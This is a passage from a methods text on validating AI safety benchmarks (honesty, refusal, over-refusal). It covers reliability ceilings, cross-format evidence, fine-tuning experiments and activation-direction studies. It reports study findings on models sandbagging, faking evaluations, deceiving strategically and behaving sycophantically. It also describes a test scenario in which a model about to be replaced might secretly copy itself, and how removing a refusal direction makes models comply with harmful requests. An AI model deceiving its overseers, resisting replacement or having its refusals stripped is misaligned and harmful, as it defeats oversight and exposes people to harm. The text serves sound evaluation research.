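A correlation near zero means little if one of the measures is mostly noise. By the formula applied earlier to children's cheating, even a perfect relation between two attributes can't produce an expected correlation above

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. To find the reliability of the human ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings at random and checked how well the halves agreed. The result for guardedness was 0.62. The questionnaire scale had a split-half reliability of 0.98, so the ceiling is √(0.98 × 0.62), or 0.78.

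The 95% interval around −0.14 runs from −0.49 to 0.16, and even its upper end is about a fifth of the ceiling. The raters agreed with three judge models about which models were guarded (correlation 0.63), so there were real differences to predict.

The outside measure is limited, though, because Contreras aimed only four of the 20 requests at guardedness, so the ratings mostly reflect caution in ordinary conversation. A count of refusal phrases in the replies correlated at 0.39 with the questionnaire and at −0.42 with the human ratings. Contreras discards the count because it conflicted with the human ratings, and it may be a bad measure. But the conflict leaves some doubt about whether the questionnaire failed to predict outright refusal or only the caution that people notice.

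Self-report is also a harder case than a safety battery, because a model only describes its behaviour on a questionnaire, while its responses to HarmBench or MASK items are the behaviour itself. We should therefore expect behavioural items to do better than −0.14 against an outside measure of the same behaviour. Evaluators still have to measure how much better, because an alpha of 0.936 did not guarantee any relation at all.

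### Questions about the exact behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, got better predictions by asking models about the specific task they were going to face. Before a card game, for example, they asked whether the model intended to flip cards carefully. They tested 11 models on four tasks, either in the same conversation as the questions or in a separate one:

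| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing on the honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking tasks, even in the same conversation. The sycophancy result seems to have come from the questionnaire itself, because the models behaved differently when it was still in view, and their sycophancy with and without it was unrelated (−0.02). The implicit bias result is stable but in the wrong direction, since a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers.

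The honesty result is evidence that a model's description of itself can predict its behavior. But it covers a narrow kind of honesty, because the task tested how well models calibrate their confidence, not whether they lie under pressure. When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the four tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive relation between self-description and behavior across separate conversations.

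The two studies also make different comparisons. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated each correlation within one model, across 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, while Contreras compared different models. Both results can be right, because a model's answers could vary with its behaviour across settings even if they were useless for ranking models. A developer choosing between models needs the kind of evidence Contreras looked for.

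### Agreement across methods and separation from rivals

In psychometrics, convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same attribute. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure is distinct from measures of other attributes. A single-disposition reading of a battery needs both, since two honesty tests can agree just by sharing a format.

Suppose evaluators measure honesty and refusal twice each, once with chat prompts and once with agent tasks. In every score, the disposition accounts for 30% of the variance, the format for 50% and noise for 20%. If the dispositions and format effects are all unrelated, the scores correlate as follows:

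| Scores compared | Same format | Different formats |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty with honesty | 0.80 (the same test repeated) | 0.30 |
| Honesty with refusal | 0.50 | 0 |

Honesty in chat correlates more strongly with refusal in chat than with honesty in agent tasks, so the format contributes more to the chat honesty score than honesty does. An evaluator who used only chat prompts would see a reliable honesty score and might not suspect this.

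Scores from different formats can fail to agree even when both formats are self-report. Besides the agree-or-disagree statements, Contreras wrote 60 scenarios in which models chose between four courses of action. The statements and scenarios covered the same habits, but the two sets of scores correlated at −0.07 on average.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between questionnaires and behaviour. In 13 open-weight models, questionnaire scores for sexism and racism correlated positively, as they do in people. The researchers also had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Models that showed more bias in these tasks tended to score lower on the matching questionnaire. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race may trigger safety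 training that an ordinary request for a letter doesn't.

The outside measure should also have a different grader from the honesty suite. On Contreras's responsiveness factor, which covers adapting to the user, self-report correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was only just significant, but an honesty suite and its outside check could easily agree simply because one model judged both.

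#### Noise can hide a rival

The reliability ceiling also applies to discriminant evidence, because noise can lower the correlation between two suites enough to make them look separate. Suppose honesty and refusal scores correlate at 0.45, with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The ceiling is then 0.55, and the correlation corrected for noise is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, so the two suites would be measuring nearly the same thing.

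To separate honesty from capability, researchers can test whether adding the honesty score improves predictions made from a capability score alone. Suppose the honesty score correlates at 0.5 with honesty on new tasks, and capability correlates at 0.6 with both. Capability alone explains 36% of the variance in honesty on the new tasks, and adding the honesty score raises this to only 39%, even though a correlation of 0.5 looks respectable on its own. The same calculation works for over-refusal, with the share of harmless requests each model refuses in place of the capability score.

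### Predicting new scenarios

Predictive evidence shows whether a score predicts behavior on new prompts, which is what the score's readers care about most. New versions of old scenarios are the easiest to predict, but a good result on them could come from shared wording. New scenarios in the same format are harder, though refusal suite scores predicted behavior on them fairly well in the SSP-Bench comparison.

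A change from chat to agents is harder still. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that most safety tests give a model a short description of a situation and treat its text answer as a sign of what it would do. They give the example of an AI system that is about to be replaced by a newer version. In the test version, a prompt explains this and asks whether the model will secretly copy itself. In the agent version, the news is in one email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody asks the agent anything. It has to work out what the email means for it, and it can take any action its tools allow.

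Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that answers might carry over to agents after all. Nobody can settle this from the original battery, however many prompts it has. An evaluator who wants to use a chat-based honesty score for an agent should first rank the models on the chat prompts, then test the same models on agent tasks that were not used to write or select those prompts.

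### Changing the disposition by training

All the evidence so far is correlational. On the causal view of validity, the strongest test is to change the supposed disposition and see whether the item scores change with it. The equation for a reflective scale predicts the pattern. If training changes only the disposition, the expected change in each item's score is

$$\Delta x_i = \lambda_i\,\Delta\xi$$

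If the battery measures one disposition, training that changes that disposition should change scores most on the items with high loadings. Two kinds of training that both reduce honesty should also produce the same pattern of changes across items, differing only in overall size.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, ran experiments that allow a rough version of this test. They fine-tuned small, older open-weight models on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice. None of this material was about lying, but training on it usually lowered honesty on MASK. On MASK's known-facts items, Llama 3.1 8B had an honesty score of 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. But on the disinformation items, it scored higher after training on wrong mathematics.

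They also used DeceptionBench, which compares a model's belief and reasoning with its final answer. The table gives the change in Llama's deception rate, in percentage points, between training on correct material and on seriously wrong material:

| Kind of deception | Code | Mathematics | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +22 | +16 | +12 |
| Strategic deception | +11 | +10 | +9 |
| Honesty evasion | −13 | +11 | +27 |
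| Sandbagging | −1 | −6 | +15 |
| Evaluation faking | 0 | −7 | −19 |
| Whole suite | +2 | +7 | +12 |

Sycophancy and strategic deception rose each time, as we would expect from a single disposition. Evaluation faking fell as the total rose, but its published percentages suggest only about 16 scenarios, so its 19-point drop is three answers. Honesty evasion fell after training on insecure code but rose more than any other measure after training on bad medical advice. It has about 40 scenarios, and the gap between these two results is roughly three standard errors. The gap should be discounted somewhat because it is the largest in the table, but it is still evidence against a single disposition.

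In another experiment, Hu and colleagues mixed varying amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary training data. Honesty on MASK's known-facts items generally fell as the share of bad advice grew, while scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests stayed level or rose. This is better evidence than a low correlation across models would be that MASK measures something other than capability. On DeceptionBench, however, Llama's deception rate did not rise steadily with the share of bad advice. It was 25.7% with none, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%, so the two honesty suites gave different results for the same training.

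#### Why moving together is not proof

Even if every honesty item had moved as predicted, one experiment of this kind would not be enough to justify treating honesty as a single disposition. Earlier researchers had found that training on bad answers also makes models give harmful and unethical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A model that has become worse in general will do worse on honesty items too, whether or not honesty is a single disposition.

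Suppose honesty about one's own work and honesty under pressure from a user are separate dispositions, and bad training data weakens both equally. Scores fall on every item, so the battery appears to measure one disposition. If the evaluator then rewards another copy of the model for admitting its own mistakes, scores may improve only on the items about its own work. A convincing case for a single disposition therefore needs several interventions, including some that target one part of the battery and some that target a rival disposition, such as willingness to refuse. Scores on the honesty items should change together under the first kind of intervention and stay the same under the second.

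### Does refusal have one internal direction or several?

Refusal has received the most precise interventions, because researchers can change a model's internal state directly. As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, or activations. Researchers average these over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. They can add it to the activations, or remove it from activations $h$ by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it:

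$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction controls refusal. Removing it made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues challenged that account in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They used optimisation to find several directions that control refusal independently, as well as cones of directions that also control it.

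Their experiments also show that an imprecise intervention can exaggerate what two behaviours have in common. Removing the averaged refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3 to 8 points in all seven models. Removing the optimised direction suppressed refusal about as well, but the drop in scores was about 40% smaller on average. Much of the apparent evidence that refusal and truthfulness share a cause was therefore a side effect of the method.

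#### Adding and removing give different answers

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. Adding any one of these directions to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse. Someone who looked only at this result would conclude that refusal is a single disposition.

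The results of removing the directions suggest otherwise. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one kind of refusal made the model answer at most 14% of the harmful prompts it had refused, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds made it answer 81%. The contrast was less clear in Qwen-7B-Chat, where removing any one of three single-kind directions made the model answer between 48% and 74%.

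The uniform result from adding a direction is also weaker evidence for a single disposition than it looks, because Gemma refused at least 93% of the harmless prompts too. If the added direction is strong enough, a model declines everything and so passes every refusal item. In signal detection terms, adding the direction made the model more willing to refuse but no better at recognising harm.

#### What the different kinds of refusal share

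Later studies mostly find a shared component alongside specific ones. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusing because a request is unsafe with declining because the model doesn't know the answer. Across 213 matched sets of four prompts, the activation directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 (1 would mean identical). A classifier trained to detect unsafe requests from the activations was right 80% to 86% of the time on unanswerable ones, but one trained on unanswerable requests was right only 58% to 63% of the time on unsafe ones.

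This matters for honesty suites that reward admitting ignorance, as BeHonest does. Scores on those items may correlate with scores on refusal items because both depend partly on a general readiness to decline. Son and colleagues kept only sets on which all six models behaved as intended, so the overlap could differ on harder prompts.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a sharper separation in Gemma 2 9B. Removing internal features linked to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still declined every request to reveal its own instructions. Removing features linked to questions about the model itself cut refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed high at 95%. But each rate comes from only 10 to 20 prompts. Much of the drop to 35% was also a change of wording,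 because the model more often dodged the question instead of formally refusing it, and a judge model found little change in how far it complied.

Over-refusal is also partly separate from refusal of harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that the average over-refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B had a similarity of only 0.41 to the direction for refusing harmful requests, and that the over-refusal direction varied with the task. Refusal and over-refusal scores can still be closely linked across models, as they were in the eight-suite study, because a factor that separates models need not be a single mechanism inside any of them.

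A single refusal item can also depend on more than one mechanism. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues in which recognising harm and refusing had separate internal directions. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal even though the model still internally registered the request as harmful. Two models can therefore fail the same item for different reasons and need different retraining.

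On balance, the internal evidence fits a general factor plus narrower factors better than either one disposition or many unrelated ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the leading systems.

### A procedure for a suite's author

Most of these checks take little work if the author plans them before collecting data. Suppose someone is building an honesty suite and hopes to report one score.

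1. Name the construct and its rivals. "Telling the truth when a user or employer would prefer a lie" is specific enough to test, and "honesty" isn't. The rivals include capability, readiness to refuse, a habit of confessing, and recognising a test. For each one, write down in advance a result that would count against the single-disposition reading.

2. Balance the items, so that no fixed habit of answering earns a high score. Record refusals, evasions and honest answers separately, even if the final formula combines them.

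3. Ask every item in a fresh conversation, and treat any exchange that needs several turns as one item. Label the prompts that share a scenario or template as a family while writing them.

4. Choose respondents that match the comparison readers will make. For a leaderboard, that means one row per model, averaged over several runs, with a list of which models share a developer or base model.

5. Report the number of items, families, models and developers, and how many items every model passed. Give the mean and spread of the correlations between items, then alpha for single items and for families. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole developers.

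6. Test for more than one dimension by predicting hidden answers. Hold out whole families in one test and all of a developer's models in another, so that near-copies can't help the prediction. Check whether any extra dimension follows the content of the prompts, their difficulty or their format.

7. Compare the score with outside measures: a test in another format with a different grader, capability and over-refusal scores, and new agent tasks. Publish the reliability ceiling next to each correlation. If the weights of a model are available, train copies of it in at least two different ways and report the change in every part of the suite.

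8. If one dimension fails, report sub-scores. Where users need a single number, the author can publish a formative index, with its weights, the reasons for them, and how far the ranking changes under other reasonable weights.

With two dozen related models, the sixth step will often be inconclusive. Reporting sub-scores is safer then, because a reader can average them but can't recover them from a total.
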